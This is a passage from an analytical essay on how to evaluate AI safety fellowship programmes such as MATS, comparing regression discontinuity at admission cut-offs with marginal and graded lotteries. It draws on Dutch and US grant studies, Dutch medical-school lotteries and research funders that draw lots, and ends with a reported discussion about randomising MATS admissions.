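|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
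| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competition | 19% | 28% |

The winners had also received about €40,000 more in research funding after four years and €180,000 more after eight, not counting the first grant. Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the competition did not differ significantly in later funding, so a gradual rise in ability with rank doesn't easily explain the gap at the cut-off.

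Their research shows no such jump at the funding line. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications, more citations and a higher *h* index, but the relation was the same before the competition as afterwards. The grant therefore improved careers without measurably improving research. A fellowship could do the same, and an evaluator who counted only jobs would not see that research had not improved.

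Part of the gap arose because fewer near misses applied for a mid-career grant. Bol and colleagues checked that this was not simply because they had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, 25% of near misses and 44% of winners succeeded. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points, or about 8 if the extra applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near misses how close they came, which costs a funder nothing. AI safety programmes could do this too.

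### Why American near misses seemed to do better

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grant worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups did not differ significantly beforehand on any of 11 characteristics, including publications and citations. Because scores didn't settle every decision, Wang and colleagues also used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

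Among those who later applied for or received NIH money, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person. But over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near misses also had $0.29 million less NIH funding each. In the fuzzy estimate, their papers received 9.67 more citations each than the winners' papers (P = 0.046).

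Rejection might have taught these scientists something or strengthened their resolve. It might also have driven out the weaker or less determined ones, leaving a stronger group behind. Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years, so these departures could greatly affect the comparison.

More near misses than winners left, so Wang and colleagues used what they call conservative removal. They deleted winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, to raise the winners' success rate as much as possible. The near misses' papers still had 1.17 times the winners' odds of being highly cited. They concluded that the loss of weaker scientists could not fully explain the result. They also found that changes of topic, institution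 or collaborators didn't account for it.

The check works if everyone who would have stayed after a rejection would also have stayed after a win. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group starts with 100 scientists, 20 of them strong, and that rejection improves nobody. Whether a winner leaves doesn't depend on ability, while every strong near miss stays.

| | Winners | Near misses |
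|---|---|---|
| Scientists who stay | 80 | 70 |
| Strong scientists among them | 16 (20%) | 20 (29%) |
| Strong scientists after removing the ten weakest winners | 16 of 70 (23%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The near misses still look better because four strong winners left but would have stayed if they had lost. A winner who already has money might well have less reason to apply again.

Other researchers later repeated the Dutch and American analyses with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, rejected applicants who reapplied did have better-cited work than winners who reapplied. The difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the line, whether or not they had reapplied. The researchers suggest that well-cited people are especially likely to reapply after a rejection, which explains the pattern more convincingly than a benefit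 from failure. They also found a smaller career advantage from winning than in the Netherlands, with 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near misses later winning another grant. Most of the funders had no strict cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate the funding line.

Counting the people who left also changes the American result. Suppose 80% of the winners and about 67% of the near misses remained active. If those who left published nothing, all the near misses together would have produced 0.67 × 1.21 ≈ 0.81 highly cited papers for every 0.80 from the winners, which is almost the same number. An AI safety evaluator who rated only the research of people still in the field would run into the same problem, so the outcome has to cover everyone who was near the cut-off at the start, including those who left.

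### The 2026 proposal for AI safety programmes

The auditor proposed applying the design to records that AI safety programmes already hold. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the secondary outcome would be publications. Evaluators would take the existing application scores, look up what happened to people on either side of the cut-off, and pool the data across programmes because most cohorts are small. If programmes couldn't pool their data, each evaluator would compare the people admitted with the near misses. The auditor pointed out that no mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow.

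Sample size is a serious difficulty. A randomised trial compares the averages of two groups, but a regression discontinuity compares the ends of two lines, which are harder to estimate. If scores are evenly spread over a band of width *h* on each side, the end of a line is *h*/2 from the middle and the variance of the scores is *h*²/12. The variance of the estimate at the end, relative to the variance at the middle, is

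1 + (*h*/2)² / (*h*²/12) = 1 + 3 = 4

The design needs about four times as many people as a trial. The table shows the total number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming 40% of near misses would have an AI safety job without the programme.

| Programme effect on having a job | Randomised trial | Strict cut-off | Cut-off that changes the admission rate by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
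| 20 points | 190 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 10 points | 770 | 3,070 | 12,300 |

The last column is four times the one before it because halving the jump in admission halves the jump in jobs, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If half of them were near their programme's cut-off and evaluators traced an equal number of applicants who just missed it, a year's data from the whole field would cover 2,000 to 2,500 people. That would be enough to detect an effect of 20 points with strict cut-offs, but not one of 10 points.

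Evaluators can avoid the fourfold penalty by comparing only people very close to the cut-off, without adjusting for their scores, as the Dutch study did. But this leaves fewer people to compare, and any difference in ability between the two sides is counted as an effect of the programme.

Pooling programmes also mixes different treatments. A near miss at one programme may attend another, so the jump in outcomes at the cut-off would measure the first programme's advantage over whatever its near misses did instead. Evaluators would have to express each score as a distance from that programme's own cut-off, and the same person could be above the cut-off at one programme and below it at another.

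Competition for jobs could inflate the estimate. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 60 jobs that would otherwise be split equally between the groups. If the programme helps fellows get ten of the jobs that near misses would have got, 40 fellows and 20 near misses end up employed. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, although the field gained nobody. The auditor recognised that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job, and suggested asking employers about the other candidates. Mid-career grants are limited too, so some of the Dutch gap may have the same cause.

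Eighteen months after the decision may also be too early to measure outcomes. If a three-month fellowship starts soon after the decision, that is little more than a year after the fellowship ends, and Ryan Kidd of MATS expects the most important results 6 to 18 months after the programme. Another participant in the discussion thought a study of career progress might need three to five years. The Dutch funding gap was more than four times as large after eight years as after four.

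### The cut-offs at MATS

MATS doesn't admit people on a single score, but an evaluator could treat each stream's ranked list as a small version of the Dutch competition and compare the last person offered a place with the first person on the waiting list.

In summer 2026 that would mean dividing 126 offers and 63 waiting-list places among dozens of streams. Even a simple comparison of all 126 with all 63 would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were about 21 points or more. With lists this short, a mentor may see large differences between neighbouring candidates. A mentor who knows how many places there are can also decide exactly who falls above the line, which breaks the design's main assumption. If MATS later admitted people from the waiting list, the contrast between the two groups would be weaker still.

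The only numerical gate is the composite score that controlled access to mentors on the empirical track. The cut-off wasn't sharp, because MATS also let people through by other routes. MATS reports that 16%, 30%, 31%, 58% and 99.7% of applicants reached mentor review, from the lowest fifth of composite scores to the highest. It gives the cut-off as 0.00 in one place, although the applicants stopped at the gate averaged 1.78. An evaluator would have to establish the real cut-off before making this comparison.

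Passing the gate also raised an applicant's chance of an offer from near zero to about 10%. This estimate is based on the second-highest fifth, which is probably the best guide to people near the gate. Streams ranked about 15% of the applicants in that group who passed, and two-thirds of all ranked applicants received offers. With an increase of only about 10 points, detecting even a 20-point programme effect would take roughly 750 / 0.10² = 75,000 applicants near the gate, or 34 times the number who applied to the whole programme.

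The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that streams ranked 19.0%, 6.8%, 30.4% and 1.6% of applicants in the lowest four tenths of the mentor-review pool, from the lowest tenth up. These figures contradict the accompanying claim that people in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked". MATS recommends a hard floor at the 30th to 40th percentile, which would make the cut-off sharper and easier to study. But a floor at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants.

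The design would suit a programme that added up its scores, admitted strictly from the top and kept the list. The Yale student group did this with its interview totals, but it had only about 15 places a round.

### Programmes that exist for a few exceptional people

Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety training, and has worked with ML4Good, raised an objection that applies however large the sample is. They argued that in a cohort of 15, the last person admitted is about as marginal as the sixteenth applicant, but the programme is mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off includes no rejected applicants comparable to those three.

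Another participant in the discussion asked whether the design would understate a programme's impact if one fellow in 60 produced about half of it. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without a fellowship. The programme may therefore contribute little to their impact, even if that impact is large, and could make the most difference to applicants near the cut-off. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the auditor thought such people were especially likely to have entered the field anyway.

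That reply is persuasive if the outcome is getting a job, but less so if it is research impact. Suppose an exceptional fellow's work is worth 50 times as much as a marginal fellow's, and the programme doubles the marginal fellow's contribution. Improving the exceptional fellow's work by 2% would produce the same gain, and the programme might do that by suggesting a better research question or helping them start a few months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that MATS probably brought forward a research agenda at Timaeus, another AI safety organisation, by more than a year. These are participants' own estimates, but a study at the cut-off leaves out people like them.

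The objection also assumes that selectors can recognise exceptional people in advance. The ML4Good rater said that nobody admitted from the bottom tenth of the ratings had ever later performed in the top tenth. This is thin evidence, because the bottom tenth of a cohort of about 15 is only one or two people. It also fits poorly with the senior researcher's ratings in Lawrence Chan's post, where neither of the two newcomers who later looked strongest had stood out at first. If exceptional people sometimes enter near the cut-off, a comparison there would include a few of them, but far too few to measure the programme's effect on them.

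The auditor accepted that the design estimates the programme's effect only for applicants near the cut-off, but argued that this is the most useful estimate for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. Whether the programme should exist at all also depends on its effect on the people at the top of the list.

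## Randomised admission at the margin

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If a programme instead draws lots among 40 applicants, the winners and losers differ only by chance, even in qualities that nobody recorded. The choice of who enters the draw affects what the programme can learn.

### What each kind of lottery measures

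Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places. A programme running a marginal lottery might admit the 100 highest scorers, reject everyone ranked below 140, and choose 20 of the 40 people in between at random. The difference in later outcomes between the 20 winners and the 20 losers estimates the programme's effect on people near the cut-off.

The effect on stronger applicants could be quite different. Oosterbeek, Ruijs and de Wolf (2020), in *Using Admission Lotteries to Estimate Heterogeneous Effects of Elite Schools*, studied oversubscribed Amsterdam schools that admit by lottery. The schools lowered achievement among students who had just qualified for the highest academic track and raised it for others.

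A marginal lottery provides almost no evidence about validity, because the 40 people in the band have nearly identical scores. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation within the band is about 5% of that for all applicants. A true validity of 0.30 would then appear as a correlation of about 0.015 within the band, which would take about 35,000 people to detect.

Measuring validity requires admitting people across a wide range of scores. In a graded lottery, the chance of admission rises with the score but is never zero. The weighting method for correcting fellows' results failed when a programme had admitted nobody from its lowest score band. A graded lottery admits some people from that band. The programme also sets the chances itself, so unrecorded impressions can't distort them. As before, each fellow's weight is one divided by their chance of admission.

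| Score band | Applicants | Chance of admission | Admitted | Successes | Weight | Estimated successes if everyone had attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 90% | 90 | 54 | 1.11 | 60 |
| Middle | 300 | 8% | 24 | 9 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| Low | 600 | 1% | 6 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

In this invented example, 53% of the fellows succeed, but only an estimated 27% of all applicants would have. If the bands are scored 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between score and success among the fellows is 0.25. Weighting raises it to 0.32, which is the estimate of validity.

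The six fellows from the low band dominate that estimate because they represent 600 people. If none of them had succeeded, the estimated validity would have been 0.58, and if two had, 0.14. The 120 weighted fellows give an estimate of the average about as precise as 16 equally weighted fellows would. Admitting 60, 45 and 15 people from the three bands would raise that number from 16 to 38, but it would produce only about 55 successes, compared with 64 under the lottery in the table and about 67 under a strict ranking.

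A programme can also reserve a few places for applicants it would normally reject and fill them by lottery. This shows how rejected applicants do when they get a mentor and a project, which programmes almost never observe. Ten places would be enough to tell a very high success rate from a very low one. If 75% of rejected applicants would succeed, the rate MATS reports for its alumni, ten random ones would nearly always include at least four successes, whereas if only 5% would succeed, ten would almost never include four. Ten places are too few for finer distinctions, since five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

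The random draw matters because low scorers whom mentors pick from a group, such as the 118 that MATS sent them, are not typical low scorers. "Golden tickets", which let one reviewer push a proposal through against the panel's judgement, provide evidence with the same drawback. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) compares the two approaches in research funding.

### How small a difference a lottery can detect

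For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between winners and losers, the difference in standard deviations has to be at least

2.80 × √(1/winners + 1/losers)

With 20 winners and 20 losers, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.89 standard deviations. An effect that large would move an average person to about the 81st percentile. Pooling five such cohorts gives 100 winners and 100 losers, and the detectable difference falls to 0.40. For job outcomes, 200 people would be just enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

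Applicants who lose the lottery but find similar training elsewhere make the effect harder to detect. If 90% of winners attend and 30% of losers get into a comparable programme, the lottery changes the share receiving training by only 60 percentage points. The measured effect shrinks to 60% of its full size, so the study needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Evaluators have to compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not they trained, because dropping the losers who got in elsewhere would remove the most persistent people from one side only.

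### What a lottery costs

A marginal lottery lowers the expected outcome because it picks 20 people at random from the band instead of taking the 20 highest scorers. The next table shows the drop, in standard deviations, for each place filled by lot. In both programmes, 40 people compete for the last 20 places.

| Validity of the score | 2,200 applicants for 120 places | 300 applicants for 30 places |
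|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.10 |

With a validity of 0.30, the lottery lowers the average outcome of the larger programme's whole cohort by 0.002 standard deviations, out of a gain from selection of about 0.61. The loss is larger in the smaller programme, at 0.04 out of 0.53, because its band of 40 covers a much wider range of scores. In the larger programme, giving a reserved place to a random rejected applicant instead of one of the lowest-scoring fellows lowers the expected outcome for that place by about 0.52 standard deviations, roughly forty times as much as filling it by marginal lottery.

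These figures include only what the score predicts. If mentors would otherwise have interviewed the 40 people and chosen among them, the lottery also loses whatever the mentors would have noticed. If a mentor's impression had a correlation of 0.10 with later outcomes within the band, choosing the better half by impression would improve average outcomes by 0.08 standard deviations over a lottery. With a correlation of 0.50, the improvement would be 0.40.

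The loss also looks larger if a few people produce most of the impact. Suppose impact has the log-normal distribution from the earlier example, in which the top tenth of researchers produce 59% of the total, and the mentor's impression correlates with the logarithm of impact. The lottery loses about 11% of the expected impact of those 20 places if the correlation is 0.10, and about 35% if it is 0.50. The loss therefore depends mostly on how well mentors can distinguish candidates with similar scores, which no AI safety programme has measured. Drawing lots after the interviews, and only among candidates the mentors can't distinguish, keeps the loss close to the table's figures.

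### Dutch medical schools

In the 1970s, the Netherlands introduced a national lottery for medical school places, weighted by marks in the final school exams. *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2013) gives the weights for 1988 to 1999.

| Average exam mark, out of 10 | Share of applicants | Relative chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or more | 2% | 2.00 |
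| 8.0 to 8.4 | 5% | 1.50 |
| 7.5 to 7.9 | 9% | 1.25 |
| 7.0 to 7.4 | 21% | 1.00 |
| 6.5 to 6.9 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Below 6.5 | 30% | 0.67 |

The remaining 11% had not sat the national exams.

Ketel and colleagues used the medical school lottery to estimate how becoming a doctor affects earnings. Losers could try again the next year, and 69% of first-time losers did, so about 72% of all applicants eventually got in. Comparing doctors with everyone else would have mixed the effects of luck and persistence, so the researchers used only the result of each person's first lottery. In effect, they divided the earnings gap between winners and losers by the gap in the share who finished medical school. Doctors earned at least 20% more in every year after graduation than they would have in their next-best occupation, and almost 50% more 22 years after the lottery.

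They also checked whether the disappointment of losing had lowered the losers' earnings. For another university course that used a lottery but didn't lead to a regulated profession, first-time winners and losers later earned the same. This is some evidence that losing a lottery doesn't damage careers, though losing a national draw for a degree course may feel different from missing a fellowship.

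The Dutch system also produced good evidence about validity. From 2000, medical schools could choose some of their students by their own criteria, and the applicants they rejected could still enter the national lottery, which was weighted by exam marks. Some of them won places at the school that had rejected them. In Houston, by contrast, the school itself took students from its list of rejected applicants.

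In *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (2019), Vos, Wouters and colleagues followed students who started at a medical school in Amsterdam between 2006 and 2009. The school scored applicants' extracurricular activities and motivation, then gave academic tests to those who passed.

| Group | Students | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
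|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the academic tests, then won the lottery | 57 | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Rejected on activities and motivation, then won the lottery | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Withdrew from selection, then won the lottery | 42 | 43% | 71% | 17% |
| Entered the lottery only | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9% |

In the study by Vos and colleagues, 56% of the 226 rejected students finished in three years, against 64% of the selected students, a gap of about two standard errors. The study reported no significant differences between rejected and selected students on any measure, but it tested the two rejected groups separately, and one had only 57 people. If performance follows a bell curve and the school accepted between a tenth and a half of those who took part, the gap implies a validity of roughly 0.11 to 0.14, with an uncertainty range from about zero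 to 0.25. The gap had almost closed by the fourth year. The procedure may have had a little validity for predicting who would finish on time, but there is no sign that it predicted who would eventually finish.

People who took part in selection, whether or not the school chose them, seemed to do better than people who relied on the lottery alone. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non-grades-based selection for medical school* (Stegers-Jager, 2017), a review of this research, reports the same pattern elsewhere, although a later study at several schools didn't consistently confirm it. One explanation is that a demanding procedure puts off less conscientious or less committed people. An AI safety programme that asks for several hours of tests may filter its applicants in the same way, so a fair comparison group has to consist of people who completed the same tests.

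This effect complicates the Rotterdam research, which is more favourable to selection. In *Selection of medical students*, Urlings-Strop, Stijnen and colleagues compared 389 selected students with 938 who entered by lottery between 2001 and 2004. The selected students were 2.6 times less likely to drop out, according to Stegers-Jager's review. But if the lottery group included students who had never tried the selection procedure, they would have widened the gap.

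Maastricht's medical school provides a better test. *Selection into medicine* (Schreurs, Cleutjens and colleagues, 2018) compared 401 students whom the school selected between 2011 and 2013 with 291 whom it rejected in the same procedure but who then got in by lottery. The two groups had the same average school marks. The school selected students using a portfolio, aptitude tests, and video scenarios with questions about how to respond. Selected students did significantly better on 11 of 30 outcomes and slightly better on another 15, but the groups did not differ significantly in dropping out or finishing late.

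Schreurs and colleagues calculated that chance would produce such a lopsided count less than once in a thousand times. That overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats the 30 outcomes as independent when they came from the same students. Still, chance alone would produce about one significant result in favour of the selected students, and there were 11, so the school's selection probably had some validity. The school had designed its tests around a list of the skills a doctor needs, which may be why it did better than Amsterdam.

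Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students in the pre-clinical stage* reports that Rotterdam students selected only on non-academic criteria did no better than lottery entrants before clinical training. Yet in an earlier Rotterdam study, non-academic criteria were the ones associated with better marks in clinical work. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, a review, calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that group differences tend to fade over the years. In *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*, ten Cate writes that by 2021 researchers had reported no differences after graduation.

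A degree for future researchers is closer to the AI safety case. Meeuwsen, Kurysheva and colleagues (2025), in *Student Selection*, compared 509 biomedical students whom Utrecht University admitted by weighted lottery from 2013 to 2015 with 520 whom it selected from 2016 to 2018. More of the selected students passed their first year and finished within four years, but the differences disappeared after adjustment for gender, age, school marks and whether the course was the student's stated choice. This doesn't show that selection failed, because school marks in science made up 40% of the selection score and adjusting for marks removes much of what selection was supposed to achieve. The two groups also started in different years, which makes this weaker evidence than the Maastricht comparison.

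Public opinion turned against the lottery in 1996, when an outstanding school-leaver lost for the third time. The government responded by guaranteeing a place to anyone with an average mark of 8 or more, and later abolished the lottery. A new law allowed it again from September 2023, partly because of concern that selection favoured applicants from privileged families. The University of Groningen's *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) made an unweighted lottery the default. Three of the country's eight medical schools now admit by lottery alone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?*, and Utrecht fills 238 places by lottery and 59 by selection.

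### Research funders that draw lots

Research funders mostly use lotteries to save reviewers' time and avoid arbitrary choices, but their draws also create comparison groups. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that set a minimum standard and draw lots among all proposals that meet it. The paper criticises this design because an outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed. A marginal lottery avoids this flaw by admitting the clear winners first.

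A marginal lottery still creates a sharp jump in the chance of admission. In the earlier example, an applicant's chance drops from certainty at rank 100 to one in two at rank 101. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) is about designs that avoid such jumps. A graded lottery is one such design. The paper cites work on a German funding scheme that held its lottery before peer review, which was associated with more women among those funded and lower estimated costs. It also cites a 2026 document in which the Swedish research council Formas describes partial randomisation in one of its 2025 calls.

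New Zealand's council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues analysed the draws as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Although the lottery was run by a national funder, the sample was smaller than one MATS cohort. If it split evenly between funded and unfunded researchers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

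The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, has used a lottery to award grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a random draw then selects from those that do. In the 2025–26 round it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. With this many awards and applications, the Academy could measure the effect of a small grant far more precisely than New Zealand could.

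The interim results in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) are about applicants. More scholars from ethnic minorities applied and won, and the British Academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily. The Academy was still using the lottery in 2026, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026).

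### The argument about randomising at MATS

No AI safety programme is known to have admitted people by lottery. None of the 17 entries in the September 2026 audit had published a randomised comparison, and the idea came up mainly in the discussion that followed. One participant, drawing on experience in global health, suggested that MATS could choose at random among its best applicants in one application round. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the data could be useful but not especially high-impact, and gave three objections.

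One objection concerned the mentors, who volunteer their time and decide whom to take. MATS regards them as its main client and has no way to make them accept fellows they don't want. Kidd said that the best mentors will work only with the best applicants, and that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

This objection is serious for reserved places and for any graded lottery that reaches far down the list, but it has much less force against a lottery among people the mentors have already approved. In summer 2026, the streams ranked 189 people and MATS made offers to 126 of them. Suppose the mentors had named 63 clear first choices and MATS had drawn lots within each stream to fill the other 63 places from the remaining 126 people. No mentor would have had to take someone who wasn't on their list. One round could have detected a difference of about 0.50 standard deviations, and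 two rounds about 0.35. The mentors would have given up their order of preference among the remaining people, and that loss would have been small only if the order was mostly noise.

Kidd also argued that every cohort matters, because his median estimate is that we are a few years from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In his view, choosing even slightly worse fellows for the most important mentors could therefore do great harm, partly by wasting the mentors' time.

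Urgency is a good reason to exempt those mentors from any lottery, and to reject the original proposal if scores carry much information. If the score has a validity of 0.30, drawing 120 fellows at random from the top 240 of 2,200 applicants would lower the cohort's average outcome by 0.09 standard deviations, about 15% of the gain from selection. It would also give enough power to detect a difference of 0.36 standard deviations in a single round. Randomising only 20 places would barely lower the average by comparison. Urgency is also a reason to test the mentors' choices. Kidd said that MATS might be doing harm by selecting badly and could perhaps improve quickly and cheaply. If the mentors' choices among near-equals are no better than chance, relying on them wastes interview time in every cohort.

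His third objection was delay, since he expects MATS's most important results 6 to 18 months after the programme. Five cohorts with 20 lottery places each would take two and a half years to recruit at the current pace, and the last results would arrive about four years after the first draw. That is too late to be of much use to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, so the objection holds against that design. A single round with 63 lottery places would give an answer in about two years. It would still miss most of the rare, very large successes that Kidd cares about, because a group of 63 might contain one or none.

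Kidd suggested having an expert panel rate fellows' final reports as a quicker measure, but this would help only with some designs. Lottery losers don't write a final report, so a panel can't compare them with the winners unless they submit work of their own. But it could compare fellows who entered with high and low scores, since all of them did the programme. A panel would therefore suit a graded lottery or reserved places, the designs mentors would like least.

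The discussion then turned to whether randomising is fair. One participant guessed that the ranking among the top applicants, up to about twice as many as there are places, is mostly noise, so a lottery among them would be ethically acceptable if the programme announced it beforehand. The participant who had proposed the trial found it harsh that the strongest applicant could miss out by chance, and noted that many people in the community believe the differences between first- and second-tier candidates are huge.

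The evidence suggests that selectors can't reliably tell applicants apart near the cut-off. Dutch grant decisions didn't predict performance when researchers compared winners with the best unsuccessful applicants, and NeurIPS committees disagreed on half of the accepted papers. The evidence doesn't show the same for the strongest applicants, and nobody has tested it among them for fellowships. A marginal lottery avoids this problem by admitting clear favourites outright, which is close to what the Dutch government did after the outcry of 1996.

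Announcing the rules also lets applicants consent. Maastricht asked applicants beforehand whether researchers could use their selection and study data, told them that refusing would not count against them, and everyone agreed. Agreeing to share data is easier than agreeing to a lottery, but programmes could ask for both on the application form. One participant suggested giving losers a certificate showing that they had reached the final draw. This would soften the loss but also change what the trial measures. If employers valued the certificate as much as the fellowship, any remaining gap between winners and losers would come from the training and contacts rather than from having the fellowship on a CV.

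Kidd at first took the proposal as a way to test selection. Its proposer replied that a trial of entry would show whether MATS helps people but reveal little or nothing about the selection criteria. That is true of a lottery confined to near-equal candidates, as the figure of 35,000 people shows, but not of a graded lottery, which can estimate both validity and the programme effect. MATS would therefore have to decide which question it wants answered before choosing a design, because the lottery among near-equal candidates, which mentors could most easily accept, would leave its selection scores untested.

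Another suggestion in the discussion was that when two programmes both want the same applicant, a coin toss could decide which one the applicant attends, so nobody would lose a place. This would show which programme helps people more, but not whether either is better than no programme. The difference between two similar fellowships is also likely to be smaller than the effect of attending one, so the comparison would need more people. Mentors at both programmes would have to agree to random assignment.
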